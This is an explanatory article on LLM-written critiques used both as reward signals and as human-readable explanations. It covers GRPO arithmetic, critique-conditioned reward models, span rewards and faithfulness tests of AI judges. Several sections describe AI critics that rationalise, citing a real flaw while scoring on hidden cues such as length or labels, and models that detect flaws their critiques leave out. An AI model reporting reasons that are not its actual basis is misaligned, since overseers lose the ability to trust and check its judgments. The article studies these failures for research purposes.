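# LLM-written critiques as both training signal and human-readable explanation

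## What an LLM critic writes and how the text becomes a penalty

An LLM critic is a language model that reads an output, usually another model's answer to a request, and writes an assessment of it in prose. This critique names alleged flaws and usually ends in a verdict, which can be a score, a pass or fail, or a preference for one answer over another. Developers turn the verdict into a training signal for the model that wrote the answer, and they show the critique to people as the reason for the verdict. Whether one critique can serve both purposes depends first on how developers convert its words into a number, and on whether the words affect that number at all.

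### Policies, reward models and two kinds of critic

A language model writes text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities. The model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer, and some procedure assigns the answer a number called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely. When a computer can verify the result of a task, such as a sum, a short program can supply the reward. For most requests nobody can write such a program, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to assign the reward.

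*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out a research agenda of learning a reward function from a user's feedback, then using reinforcement learning to find behaviour that scores well under it. The agenda is based on the assumption that, for many tasks, people can judge an outcome more easily than they can produce it.

The feedback usually comes in pairs. For a prompt $x$, a person or a stronger model marks one answer $y^+$ as better than another answer $y^-$, and training minimises the average over many pairs of

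$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the other. The result is a scalar reward model: an answer goes in and a bare number comes out. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, contrast it with a generative reward model, which compares candidate answers by writing a critique and then predicting the preferred one. A generative reward model of this kind is an LLM critic that happens to work on pairs.

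The word "critic" has an older meaning in reinforcement learning. Many algorithms train a network alongside the policy to estimate how much reward the policy can expect from a given point onwards. The algorithm subtracts this estimate from the actual reward to measure whether an answer did better or worse than expected. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) uses "critic model" in this sense, for a network that is typically as large as the policy. "Value model" is a clearer name, because the network outputs a numerical estimate rather than a written explanation.

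### One function, two critiques

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, illustrate the work of CriticGPT, OpenAI's critic for code, with a small security task. The user wants a Python function that takes a file path and returns the file, but refuses access to anything outside the directory "/safedir". A plausible wrong answer looks like this:

```python
import os

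def open_safe(path):
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise PermissionError(path)
    return open(full)
```

The check compares characters and ignores where a directory name ends. The path "/safedir_other/x" begins with the same eight characters as "/safedir", so the function opens the file even though it is in a different directory. CriticGPT's comment identified this weakness in an answer to the task. It also mentioned symbolic links (entries that redirect to a file elsewhere) and recommended a check that compares whole path components.

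Suppose a critic assesses the function twice and gives it 3 out of 10 both times. Its bug critique reads: "The startswith check ignores directory boundaries, so /safedir_other/x passes and the function opens a file outside the permitted directory. Score: 3/10." Its style critique reads: "The function has no docstring, the name 'full' is vague, and the error message gives the path but no explanation. Score: 3/10."

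Every claim in the style critique is true, but a programmer who relied on it would add a docstring, rename a variable and still ship the security hole. The two critiques therefore differ greatly in how useful they are to a person, yet they may have exactly the same effect on the policy, depending on which part of the critique the training pipeline passes on.

### From a score to an update

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is a widely used way to turn scores into changes in the policy. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) traces it to the DeepSeekMath project of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The motive was memory. GRPO modifies an earlier algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which has to keep a value model loaded throughout training. GRPO removes the value model and compares answers with each other instead. For each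 prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ answers, a reward procedure gives them the scores $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation of the group's scores. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{ref})$$

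averaged over prompts. The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the updated policy, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. With a positive advantage the objective grows as the answer becomes more likely, and with a negative advantage it grows as the answer becomes less likely. Clipping takes away the gain from moving the ratio further than $\varepsilon$ in the favoured direction. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, charges the policy for drifting away from a fixed reference model.

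Two properties of this arithmetic matter for critiques. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that every token in an answer receives the same advantage. If the flawed function ends up with a negative one, the harmless import line and the faulty startswith call become less likely together. The other property is that the advantage depends on the company an answer keeps. Four invented groups, each with four answers scored out of ten, give these values:

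| Scores in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 8, 6 | 5 | 2.12 | −0.94, −0.94, +1.41, +0.47 |
| 3, 2, 2, 1 | 2 | 0.71 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5.25 | 0.43 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

A function with a score of 3 gets a penalty when the other attempts are better and an encouragement when they are worse, even if its critique is the same. Someone who reads "3/10" under the function therefore cannot tell which way training pushed it. In the last row, all four critiques end in the same score, so they give the policy no training signal, however careful they are. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes the same effect for problems that all or none of the sampled answers solve, where every advantage is zero and the gradient disappears apart from the drift term.

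In the third row, the best answer leads by only one point, yet it earns a larger advantage than the best answer in the first row, which beats the next best by two points and the weakest by five. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences, and with it whatever the critic's scores conveyed about how serious a flaw is. Li and colleagues, who use GRPO to train the critic itself, subtract the mean but don't divide. With their variant, the best answer would get +0.75 in the third row and +3 in the first, so the advantages would still reflect severity.

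### A verdict taken from the end of the text

The simplest route from a critique to a reward is a few lines of code that find the score, or the letter of the preferred answer, and discard everything else. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives the underlying process for a choice between answers $y_A$ and $y_B$ as a product of two probabilities:

$$P(c,l \mid x,y_A,y_B) = P(c \mid x,y_A,y_B)\cdot P(l \mid x,y_A,y_B,c)$$

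Here $c$ is the critique and $l$ is the letter. According to the paper, an advantage of this design is that writing $c$ forces the model to identify what matters in the case at hand, for instance that the logic of a piece of code matters more than its comments. The formula allows this but does not guarantee it. The critique can change the letter because the letter comes after it, but the second factor is also conditioned on the two answers, so a model could choose the letter from them alone and ignore the critique. Only the second factor is supervised, so nothing in this training target depends directly on the quality of the critique.

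The parser extracts a score of 3 from both the bug critique and the style critique of the path function, so the policy gets the same update either way. Training discourages such security holes only if critics tend, over many samples, to score functions that have them lower than functions that don't.

The reward can also be based on the model's confidence in its letter instead of the parsed letter itself. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, separates generative reward models that rely on the model's token probabilities from those that produce textual feedback, but a system can combine the two. In the scheme that *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes, the model writes an explanation and then a letter, and the reward for answer A is the logarithm of the probability of the token "A". The reward is −0.05 if that probability is 95%, and −0.60 if it is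 55%. This signal is finer than a bare letter, but a person reading the text may not see the difference, because the critique and the "A" can be the same in both cases.

The definition also does not specify whether the probability should be computed after the model has written its explanation. It makes the probability depend on the formatted input, which contains the instructions, the user's prompt and the two answers, and has no separate symbol for the explanation. The explanation can influence the reward only if the program computes the probability after the explanation is written. A reader of the output could not tell if the program instead computed the probability straight from the input.

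### A score head that takes the critique as input

A scalar reward model is normally a language model whose head, the final layer that chooses words, is replaced by a reward head, a small network that outputs one number. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, kept both heads. Their model first writes a critique, and the reward head then computes a score from the prompt, the answer and the critique.

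Training takes three steps. The model first learns to write critiques by imitating "oracle" critiques from a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. It then writes its own critiques for every answer in the dataset, and these replace the oracle critiques. Finally, the reward head trains on these critiques with the pairwise loss given above, while a second loss term, with an adjustable weight, preserves the model's ability to write critiques. The larger model, rather than human annotators, supplied both the oracle critiques and the preference labels.

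On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 answer pairs that tests whether a reward model scores the better answer higher, the design beat conventional reward models by 4.65 percentage points at 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 at 70 billion. The gains were smaller when Ankner and colleagues used the scores to pick the best of sixteen answers on ArenaHard, a benchmark of open-ended requests. There, the win rate was higher than with conventional reward models by 1.84 points at 8 billion parameters and by 0.89 at 70 billion.

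A further experiment shows that the critique's text affects the score. When the reward head was trained on the oracle's critiques and then had to use the model's own, average accuracy on RewardBench fell by 5.60 points for the smaller model and 3.03 for the larger. By subtraction, that left the smaller model about a point worse than a conventional reward model with no critique. If the head ignored the critique, the source of its training critiques would have made little difference. The experiment doesn't show which features of the text matter. The head might respond to the named flaw, or to tone, length or the number of objections, and it also receives the answer itself as input. It could therefore give the path function a 3 after both the bug critique and the style critique.

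Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, wanted a method that does not need a stronger teacher model, because the developers of the strongest models do not have one. In their method, Critic-RM, a language model writes several candidate critiques of each answer, each with a whole-number score. A filter keeps only the critiques whose scores agree with human preference labels, and summarising and ranking then refine the remaining critiques. The model is then trained jointly to write critiques and to predict rewards from the answer and the critique together, with the emphasis shifting gradually from the first task to the second. The finished model's reward is a separate, continuous number, so the whole-number scores are not used after the filtering stage. Yu and colleagues report accuracy gains of 3.7% to 7.3% over standard reward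 models and over language models prompted to act as judges.

The filter tests a critique by whether its score agrees with human preferences. Suppose people preferred a correct version of the path function, and the critic gave that version an 8. The bug critique and the style critique would both pass, because both score the flawed version at 3. The later refinement steps might demote the style critique, but the agreement test does not. Yu and colleagues found that the surviving critiques improved the correction of faulty reasoning steps, with accuracy gains of 2.5% to 3.2%. This is evidence that the critiques contain usable information, but it does not establish that the reward depends on the same information.

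In Critic-RM, Yu and colleagues also treat the critique as a latent variable, an unobserved step between the answer and the preference. They write the probability of a preference as a sum over all the critiques the model might have written, each weighted by how likely it was. Ankner and colleagues put a version of this into practice by sampling up to sixteen critiques of the same answer and averaging the rewards. Accuracy rose only on reasoning tasks, by at most 0.70 points for the smaller model and 0.49 for the larger. Averaging also makes it harder to show a person the critique behind a reward, because perhaps nine of the sixteen critiques are about the path check and seven about the docstring, and no single one explains the average reward.

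### Critique spans as rewards on tokens

The routes above reduce a critique to one number for the whole answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, extract more. They have GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reason step by step about an answer, write a critique, and then list "good spans" and "poor spans", which are exact quotations from the answer. The instructions require the critique to support each span. A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, learns from these examples to produce a critique and a list of spans in one go, and this smaller model provides the rewards during training. A token $y_t$ receives a reward $\delta_t$ of +1 if it lies in a good span, −1 if it lies in a poor span and 0 otherwise. The basic update direction is

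$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where each gradient term points towards parameters that make the token $y_t$ more likely, and a reward of −1 reverses it.

This means the two critiques lead to different updates, even though both come with the same score of 3 out of 10. The bug critique puts −1 on the faulty startswith call, so its update addresses the bug. The style critique puts −1 on the variable name and the error line, and leaves the startswith call alone or even marks it as good.

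However, the rewards keep only the position and sign of each judgment, not the reason for it. A critique that quoted the startswith call and objected that it was slow would produce the same rewards as the bug critique. The penalty also spreads a little, because Text2Grad trains with PPO, which uses a value model alongside the LLM critic and passes part of each reward back to earlier tokens. In Wang and colleagues' simplified analysis, the share falls by about 5% per token, so a harmless token twenty places before a poor one still receives about 36% of its penalty.

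The quality of the spans varies by task. On programming problems, 84% of the tokens that the smaller model marked as poor were also poor in the reference annotation, and the model found 71% of the poor tokens in that annotation. On general question answering, the figures were 46% and 22%. Wang and colleagues argue that the first figure in each pair matters more, since a reward with the wrong sign corrupts the update while a missing one only makes it sparser. The question-answering signal is weak by that standard, although they also report a more favorable 82% agreement with human annotators on the same dataset.

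Text2Grad still produced better policies than PPO with a single score per answer. Its average pass rate on four coding tests was 66.1%, compared with 62.5% for PPO, and its score on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, was 34.7, compared with 32.4. When GPT-4o listed spans without first writing out its reasoning, the coding average dropped to 59.2%, below both PPO and the 61.1% of the model before this training. On summarisation, the version without reasoning still beat PPO. Writing reasons first seems to help the annotating model choose better spans, at least for code and question answering. This is an average benefit across a dataset, so many individual critiques may still not explain the spans listed beneath them. The smaller model writes its list after the critique but also has the answer as input, so it can base the rewards on the critique or directly on the answer. Wang and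 colleagues check that each span is a real quotation from the answer, and fewer than 2.5% fail, but this check cannot detect a real quotation that the critique gives no reason to list.

### A person between the critique and the label

A critique can also influence the policy through a human judge, who reads the answer with the critique and rates the answer. Many such ratings are used to train a reward model that scores the policy's answers. Leike and colleagues proposed the general form, recursive reward modelling, in which an agent trained on a simpler task helps the user evaluate the next agent. In one of their examples, an agent writes a fantasy novel. Reading whole novels to rate them is slow, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the prose to help the user rate the novel. McAleese and colleagues built this kind of assistance for code and found that contractors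 given a critic's comments commonly kept some and deleted others.

The critic's own score can be left out here, and the text's effect depends on how the judge uses it. A judge given the bug critique can call the function with "/safedir_other/x", see that it opens the file and give a low rating. A judge given the style critique may well decide that the function works and needs tidying. The two critiques would therefore probably lead to different labels, even though their verdicts are the same. This route ties the text's two jobs, training signal and explanation, most closely together, because the text affects training only by informing or misinforming a reader. The judge may also ignore a true criticism or accept a false one, and that mistake then carries over into the label.

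The critique and the penalty are less closely connected later in the process, because a conventional reward model trained on the ratings receives the answer without the critique. When the policy writes a new path check months later, the penalty reflects what the reward model generalised from thousands of earlier labels. A critique from the labelling stage would explain why a person marked down one earlier function, but not why the reward model penalised the new one.

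Some developers use the critique to revise the answer and then train on the outcome. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), one of the critic's rewards depends on whether the revised answer is better than the original, as judged by a model that does not see the critique.

### The 2018 warning about rationalisation

Leike and colleagues anticipated both the appeal and the problems of giving reasons in words, six years before Critique-out-Loud and Critic-RM. They listed natural language among the approaches that might make reward modelling work in complex domains, and they gave three reasons. People find it natural to give feedback in words, a reward model that represents its objective in language might generalise in ways people can predict, and abstract concepts may be easier to interpret in sentences than in visualisations of a network's internals.

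Their assumption that judging is easier than doing fails for yes-or-no questions, where the answer contains so little that checking it can be as hard as finding it. They argued that the assumption holds again if the user also demands an explanation, since an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. A critic's verdict is a similarly minimal answer. Li and colleagues make the related point that a critic choosing between two options can reach the right verdict through an unreliable critique. If the 2018 argument is right, asking for the critique would let a person catch this.

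That works only if the critique reports the actual basis for the score. Leike and colleagues warned that, by default, a reward model's internal representations might not correspond neatly to short expressions in natural language. They wrote that developers would probably have to train for the correspondence specifically, "without producing rationalizations". For example, a critic might lower the path function's score because the answer is shorter than most good answers, and only then find the bug and cite it as the reason. Checking the code would confirm every claim in the critique, but the critic would deduct the same points from the next short answer even if its path check were sound.

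## What makes a critique an explanation

A critique can fail as an explanation in ways other than rationalisation. Its claims may be false, impossible for the reader to check, or more convincing than they should be.

### Faithful, correct, checkable, persuasive

A critique is faithful if it states the considerations that produced its verdict. It is correct if its claims about the answer are true, and checkable if a given reader has the time and knowledge to confirm or refute them. It is persuasive if the reader believes it. Each claim in the table below accompanies a score of 3/10 for the path function, and the cause given for each score is invented. The reader is a programmer with ten minutes and a Linux laptop.

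| Claim in the critique | True? | What lowered the score | What the programmer makes of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The startswith check lets /safedir_other/x through." | Yes | The answer is short | Confirms it with one call |
| "The function returns the file's text instead of a file object." | No | This claim | Rejects it on sight |
| "On Windows the function refuses every file, because abspath adds a drive letter." | Yes | This claim | Has no Windows machine to test it on |
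| "The path /safedir/../etc/passwd gets through, because abspath leaves the two dots in place." | No | The missing docstring | Believes it, because this is a well-known kind of attack |

The startswith complaint would help the programmer most, although it did not affect the score. The complaint about the return value would not help anyone repair the function, but it would help someone predict the critic, which will presumably mark down the next function that ends in the same line. Running the function once would refute the claim about the two dots, because abspath turns that path into /etc/passwd, which the check rejects. A reader who recognises the attack may believe the claim without testing it.

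Real critiques mix good and bad claims. CriticGPT reviewed a longer version of this function. Besides flagging the path check, it objected that the code opened files only for reading, which it said could create vulnerabilities. McAleese and colleagues present this review as an example of a critic that catches a security hole but overstates the other issues. In their next example, a review of some encryption code, at least one comment describes a bug that does not exist. It therefore makes more sense to check each claim for the four properties than to check the critique as a whole.

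Benchmarks for critics have not always tested a critique's claims. According to *RealCritic* (2025), in the earlier benchmark CriticBench a model writes a detailed analysis of a solution, and the critique counts as high quality if its verdict is correct. By that standard, the style critique of the path function is as good as the bug critique, because both correctly reject a faulty function.

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, give checkability a precise form. They define a critique as a claim together with a witness, which is an object that certifies the error and that someone can verify from a short excerpt of the answer. The path "/safedir_other/x" is a witness against the path function. Given a question $q$, an answer $a$ and a witness $w$, a verifier $V$ with a limited budget $B$ reaches one of three results:

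$$\text{Check}_V(w;\,q,a,B)\in\{\text{upheld},\ \text{rejected},\ \text{unresolved}\}$$

The critique is valid if the result is "upheld". Under this definition, whether a critique can be checked depends on the reader. The Windows claim is unresolved for the programmer with the Linux laptop but upheld for a colleague with a different machine. The definition also assumes that the verifier never upholds an invalid witness, and the programmer who believes the claim about the two dots violates that assumption. Marro and colleagues designed the scheme for fields such as mathematics and code, and they note that subjective evaluation often has no witnesses. For example, no input to the path function can prove that "full" is a vague name for a variable.

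Nothing in the formula refers to the critic, so even a perfect check of every claim leaves faithfulness open.

### Editing the critique

Checking directly whether a critique is faithful would require knowing how the critic reached its verdict. Zhao and Daumé, in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, point out that nobody knows in advance how a complex network combines its inputs, and that a person could not understand a full record of the computation. They add that people often confuse faithfulness with plausibility, so a reader's impression is a poor test. Researchers therefore change something from outside and observe whether the verdict and the reasons also change.

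One way to test whether a critique affects the score is to edit the critique. An experimenter could delete the sentence about startswith, then have the critic score the function again with the shortened critique as input. If the score rises from 3 to 7, the text had an influence. But the deletion also makes the critique shorter and milder, so the experimenter needs a control, such as deleting a remark of similar length about the docstring. A score that stays at 3 is also ambiguous, because the critic still has the function as input and may detect the bug again. Ankner and colleagues ran a coarse version of this test when they swapped one model's critiques for another's and found that the reward head became less accurate.

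### Labels that should make no difference

An experimenter can also keep the texts the same and change something around them that has no bearing on their quality. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) did this with five open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which compared two summaries of a document and explained their choice. The dataset contained 1,000 summaries on subjects from business to mathematics.

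The judges worked under five conditions. In the blind condition, the summaries had no labels. In the truth condition, the two summaries had their correct labels, "LLM" and "TradML" (traditional machine learning). The flip condition swapped these labels, and the placebo condition used credible badges that carried no information. In the reveal-after condition, the judge gave a verdict with the swapped labels and then saw the correct ones.

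In most experiments, the same language model wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so the "TradML" label was wrong even in the truth condition. This isolates the effect of the labels, because the summaries give little other basis for a preference. Two human annotators each compared 100 pairs and judged 94 and 92 of them to be ties.

Tapwal and colleagues also compared three ways of asking. The direct prompt asked for a verdict and a short explanation. The structured prompt added four criteria, namely accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Their own protocol, Proof-Before-Preference, required evidence before any verdict. These are the results for one judge, Gemma-2-9B, over 1,000 comparisons:

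| Prompt | Ties, blind | Chose summary 1, blind | Chose summary 1, truth condition (label "LLM") | Chose summary 1, placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 540 | 1,000 | 960 |
| Structured | 840 | 97 | 680 | 540 |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 937 | 34 | 39 | 39 |

With the direct prompt, adding two words of labelling turned a nearly even split into a unanimous preference. Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B also became unanimous, while Llama-3.1-8B went from 470 to 860 and Qwen2.5-7B from 460 to 750. Placebo badges also had large effects, but not always in the same direction, and Qwen's count for the first summary fell to 230. Without labels, the structured prompt made ties much more common, but adding the labels turned most of those ties into preferences for the "LLM" summary. Asking for criteria gave the judges more headings under which to justify a choice but did not stop the labels from influencing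 it.

The flip condition is harder to interpret because the paper defines the side favoured by the swapped labels inconsistently. The main text reports that judges with the direct prompt hardly moved towards that side, but the appendix describes the same condition as strong anchoring and gives counts in which Gemma chose the first summary 800 times. We therefore can't tell from these figures which way misleading labels pushed the judges. In the reveal-after condition, judges with the direct prompt changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases once they saw the correct labels, compared with 5% to 22% with Proof-Before-Preference.

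Tapwal and colleagues measured the explanations separately from the verdicts. When a judge gave the same verdict with and without labels, they compared its two explanations using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the content of a text. On a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for maximally different, the average distance was between 0.75 and 0.81. By their formula, 0.75 corresponds to a cosine similarity of −0.5, which is surprising for two explanations of the same verdict on the same pair. In the paper's other experiments, the distance stayed below 0.3. A change in wording is also weak evidence of a change in reasons, since any addition to a prompt can alter the phrasing of the output. Tapwal and colleagues rightly treat the measure as only a relative diagnostic.

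A more specific measure was the share of explanations that resembled a description of the label the condition favoured. This share was about 43% for Mistral, 25% to 35% for Llama, and 10% or less for the other three judges. So some judges gave reasons that matched the labels even where the labels had not changed the verdict, while others rarely did.

Unlike labels, length and tone are not artificial cues. In two further experiments, Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text or rewrote it in a more assertive tone without changing its facts. With the direct prompt, 4% to 11% of verdicts moved towards the altered summary. The changes affected the explanations more, with 30% to 55% echoing the padding and 48% to 67% echoing the confident tone. The concern is that a judge will reward length but call it "detail", or reward certainty but call it "precision", so that someone who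 reads only the explanation would think the judge had used a reasonable criterion.

### Fixing the evidence before the score

In Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes a short note on each summary for each criterion, and every note must quote or cite the passage that supports it. The protocol then locks the notes so that the judge cannot revise them to suit a preference. Using only these notes, the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion. The sum of the scores, weighted equally, determines the ranking, which the judge justifies in one sentence that refers to the notes. Applied to the path function, the protocol would require the critic to quote the startswith call and state what is wrong with it before deducting any points.

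The protocol greatly reduced the effect of the labels. Across the five judges, revealing the labels changed the number of choices for the "LLM" summary by at most ten in 1,000. With padded or assertive summaries, at most 2% of verdicts changed.

Much of this stability consists of ties, however. In the blind condition, the judges called a tie in 82% to 94% of comparisons. Human annotators called ties at a similar rate on these pairs, and a tie is a sensible answer when two texts are equally good. But a judge that always called a tie would be unaffected by labels and useless for training. Tapwal and colleagues separately had the judges compare language-model summaries with ones from older extractive methods, where the quality really differed, and the judges chose the language model's version at least 970 times in 1,000. The paper does not report how well Proof-Before-Preference in particular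 separates good answers from bad ones, which a training signal must do.

The lock also depends on the judge following its instruction to score from the notes alone, because the published prompt still contains the document, both summaries and their labels. A label could influence which passages the judge quotes, or the judge could consult the summaries again while scoring. Withholding the texts and labels at the scoring step would be stricter. The study gives no confidence intervals and covers only summarisation, so the size of the benefit for other kinds of critique is unknown.

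### Invariance is a surrogate for faithfulness

Tapwal and colleagues begin with the ordinary idea of a faithful explanation, one that reflects exactly the evidence that determined the ranking. They formalise it as

$$\Pr(r\mid X,e)=\Pr(r\mid X)$$

where $r$ is the ranking, $X$ the evidence in the texts and $e$ the explanation. The equation requires that someone who knows the evidence learns nothing more about the ranking from the explanation. It is a doubtful definition. A judge that always wrote "I considered both texts carefully" would satisfy it. A critic that samples its words at random might notice the path bug on one run and score 3, then miss it on the next and score 8. Each critique could be an honest record of its own run, yet the equation would fail, because the critique helps to predict the score.

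The study does not test this equation, because nobody can observe or control every relevant feature of a text. It tests cue invariance instead, which requires that for fixed evidence, changing an irrelevant cue $C$ leaves both the verdicts and the measurable properties $\phi$ of the explanations as they were:

$$\Pr(r\mid X,C)=\Pr(r\mid X),\qquad \mathbb{E}[\phi(e)\mid X,C]=\mathbb{E}[\phi(e)\mid X]$$

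A critic can pass this test and still be unfaithful, because the test only covers the cues that someone thought to vary. The critic that deducts points from short functions and then cites a real bug would pass if the test varied author labels and badges, since these would change neither its scores nor its reasons, but it would fail if the test varied length.

Conversely, a judge that wrote "I preferred the first summary because its label says LLM" would violate invariance but faithfully report a bad reason. Tapwal and colleagues call invariance necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. "Reliable" fits because it covers the quality of the reasons as well as how faithfully they are reported. The experiments do establish that these judges' verdicts had influences that the direct prompt's explanations were not designed to reveal.

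### Whether the text supports the verdict

Zhao and Daumé test a narrower property, and their test requires no irrelevant cue. They argue that a faithful explanation cannot support a prediction and its opposite equally well. In their example, a model classifies hotel reviews as truthful or deceptive. GPT-4 cited a review's positive language both when asked to defend the answer "truthful" and when asked to defend "deceptive".

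They call their measure prediction-explanation consistency, or PEX. For a question $q$, an answer $a$ and an explanation $e$, it compares the model's odds on its answer with and without the explanation:

$$C'(e)=\log\frac{M(a\mid q,e)}{M(\neg a\mid q,e)}-\log\frac{M(a\mid q)}{M(\neg a\mid q)}$$

Here $M$ is the probability the model assigns and $\neg a$ is the opposite answer. The score is positive when the explanation makes the model more confident in its answer and negative when it makes the model less confident. Following earlier work on weight of evidence, Zhao and Daumé count scores above 2 as consistent.

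Suppose a critic gives the path function an 80% probability of failing before it reads any critique. If the bug critique raises this to 97%, the measure is 3.48 − 1.39, or about 2.1. If the style critique lowers it to 70%, the measure is about −0.5. The style critique would then be weak evidence against the verdict it came with, perhaps because reviewers who complain only about docstrings have usually found nothing worse.

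Zhao and Daumé fine-tuned three models to classify two datasets of hotel and product reviews well, then scored the models' explanations. Scores were below zero for 61.7% of explanations from Yi-1.5, 75.4% from Llama-2 and 85.6% from Mistral. The figure in the paper's summary, more than 62%, is roughly the result for the best of the three models.

These percentages need careful interpretation because the measure depends on the model's initial confidence. A model that is 99.9% sure of its answer, and 99% sure after reading its own explanation, gets a score of −2.3. That counts as inconsistent even though the model still strongly favours the same answer. Fine-tuned classifiers are often very confident, and adding an explanation makes the prompt differ from their training format, so some negative scores may reflect lost confidence rather than bad reasons. The scores also vary with the prompt.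 Rank correlations between pairs of alternative formats were weak to moderately strong, with confidence intervals that together spanned 0.21 to 0.60.

Zhao and Daumé have better evidence that the measure captures something real. They sampled many explanations for each prediction and trained the models to prefer high-scoring explanations to low-scoring ones. They then trained a "student" model to imitate the original classifier from 10 or 20 examples with explanations, and tested whether it could predict the classifier's answers on new reviews that came without explanations. If an explanation reveals how the classifier decides, it should help the student. Explanations from the consistency training raised the student's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, by between 1.5 and 9.7 points over the earlier explanations. For Llama-2 on hotel reviews, the student scored 59.6 with no explanations,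 58.3 with the earlier ones, and 63.4 with those from the consistency training.

The student test assesses a whole set of explanations, so it cannot validate any single one. A high consistency score cannot do so either, because a sentence such as "This function is insecure and should fail" would considerably raise the odds of a failing verdict without giving any reason for it. The consistency measure therefore works best for finding critiques that do not support their scores. Rationale consistency is a different measure, which compares a critic's reasons with those of human experts.

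### Flaws that a model detects but does not name

The tests so far start from the reasons a critique gives, but a critique can also leave reasons out. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked whether a model that can tell an answer is poor can also point out the flaw to a person. Where it cannot, the model's score would contain a penalty that no critique explains.

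Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained language models to summarise what a passage said about a particular topic, such as the setting of a story, to judge whether a summary had flaws, and to write critiques of it. They trained each model on all three tasks because a model that could recognise a mistake in one task should in principle be able to use that knowledge in the others. They calculated the judgment about flaws, which involved no text, as the probability of the word "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

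Human reviewers found about 50% more flaws in summaries of long passages when they had eight critiques from the model than when they worked alone. On the model's own summaries, the critiques raised the share in which reviewers found a flaw from 54% to 78% and lowered the average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Developers use ratings like these to train reward models, so the critiques would have changed the training signal.

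Reviewers could also have given lower ratings because the suggestions led them to make false complaints. To check this, Saunders and colleagues asked people to write misleading summaries, each with a subtle, deliberate flaw, and to record the flaw. Reviewers found it 45% of the time with suggestions and 27% without. The summary writers also judged the reviewers' other complaints, and considered 71% valid with suggestions and 73% without. Suggestions therefore increased valid complaints from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary with little loss of accuracy. However, more than a quarter of complaints were invalid either way, and reviewers edited only 15.3% of the suggestions they adopted.

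Critiques gave no significant help with much harder material, however. McAleese and colleagues later asked contractors to pick the working program from a pair of solutions to a difficult competition problem. The contractors had 20 minutes and could not run the code. The team suspected that the critics could not find the bugs, since each critique was a single attempt and it had taken many samples to produce a working solution.

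### The generator, discriminator and critique gaps

To find out how much a model leaves unsaid, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities on a common scale, the quality of the answers that each one yields:

- **Generation (G)** is the average quality of a single answer from the model.
- **Discrimination (D)** is the quality after the model writes two answers and keeps the one that it considers less likely to have flaws.
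- **Critique (C)** is the quality after the model writes two answers and a critique of each, a person judges how valid and severe the critiques are, and the answer with the less serious critique survives.

The GD gap is D minus G, and measures how well the model can identify its own poor answers. The GC gap is C minus G, and measures how much the model's critiques help someone else choose. The CD gap is D minus C. If it is positive, the model's own judgment leads to better choices than its critiques do, which suggests that the critiques omit some of what the model detects.

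Suppose the model writes two versions of the path function, one with the startswith bug and one without. It assigns a 90% probability of a flaw to the faulty version and 20% to the other, so discrimination picks the correct version. But its critiques point out a docstring problem in the faulty version and a long line in the correct one. A person comparing these critiques has no good reason to choose either version. Over many such pairs, D would exceed C.

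Discrimination and critique both improved on plain generation, except on tasks the models could not do at all. For topic-based summarisation, the CD gap was positive and stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. Among four artificial tasks with known answers, the gap was positive for a logic puzzle that required satisfying a set of conditions, and negative for addition and a reading-comprehension test. It seemed to shrink as models got larger on most of these tasks, but not on reading comprehension. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not express in critiques, and that their results did not show whether the gap could be closed in general.

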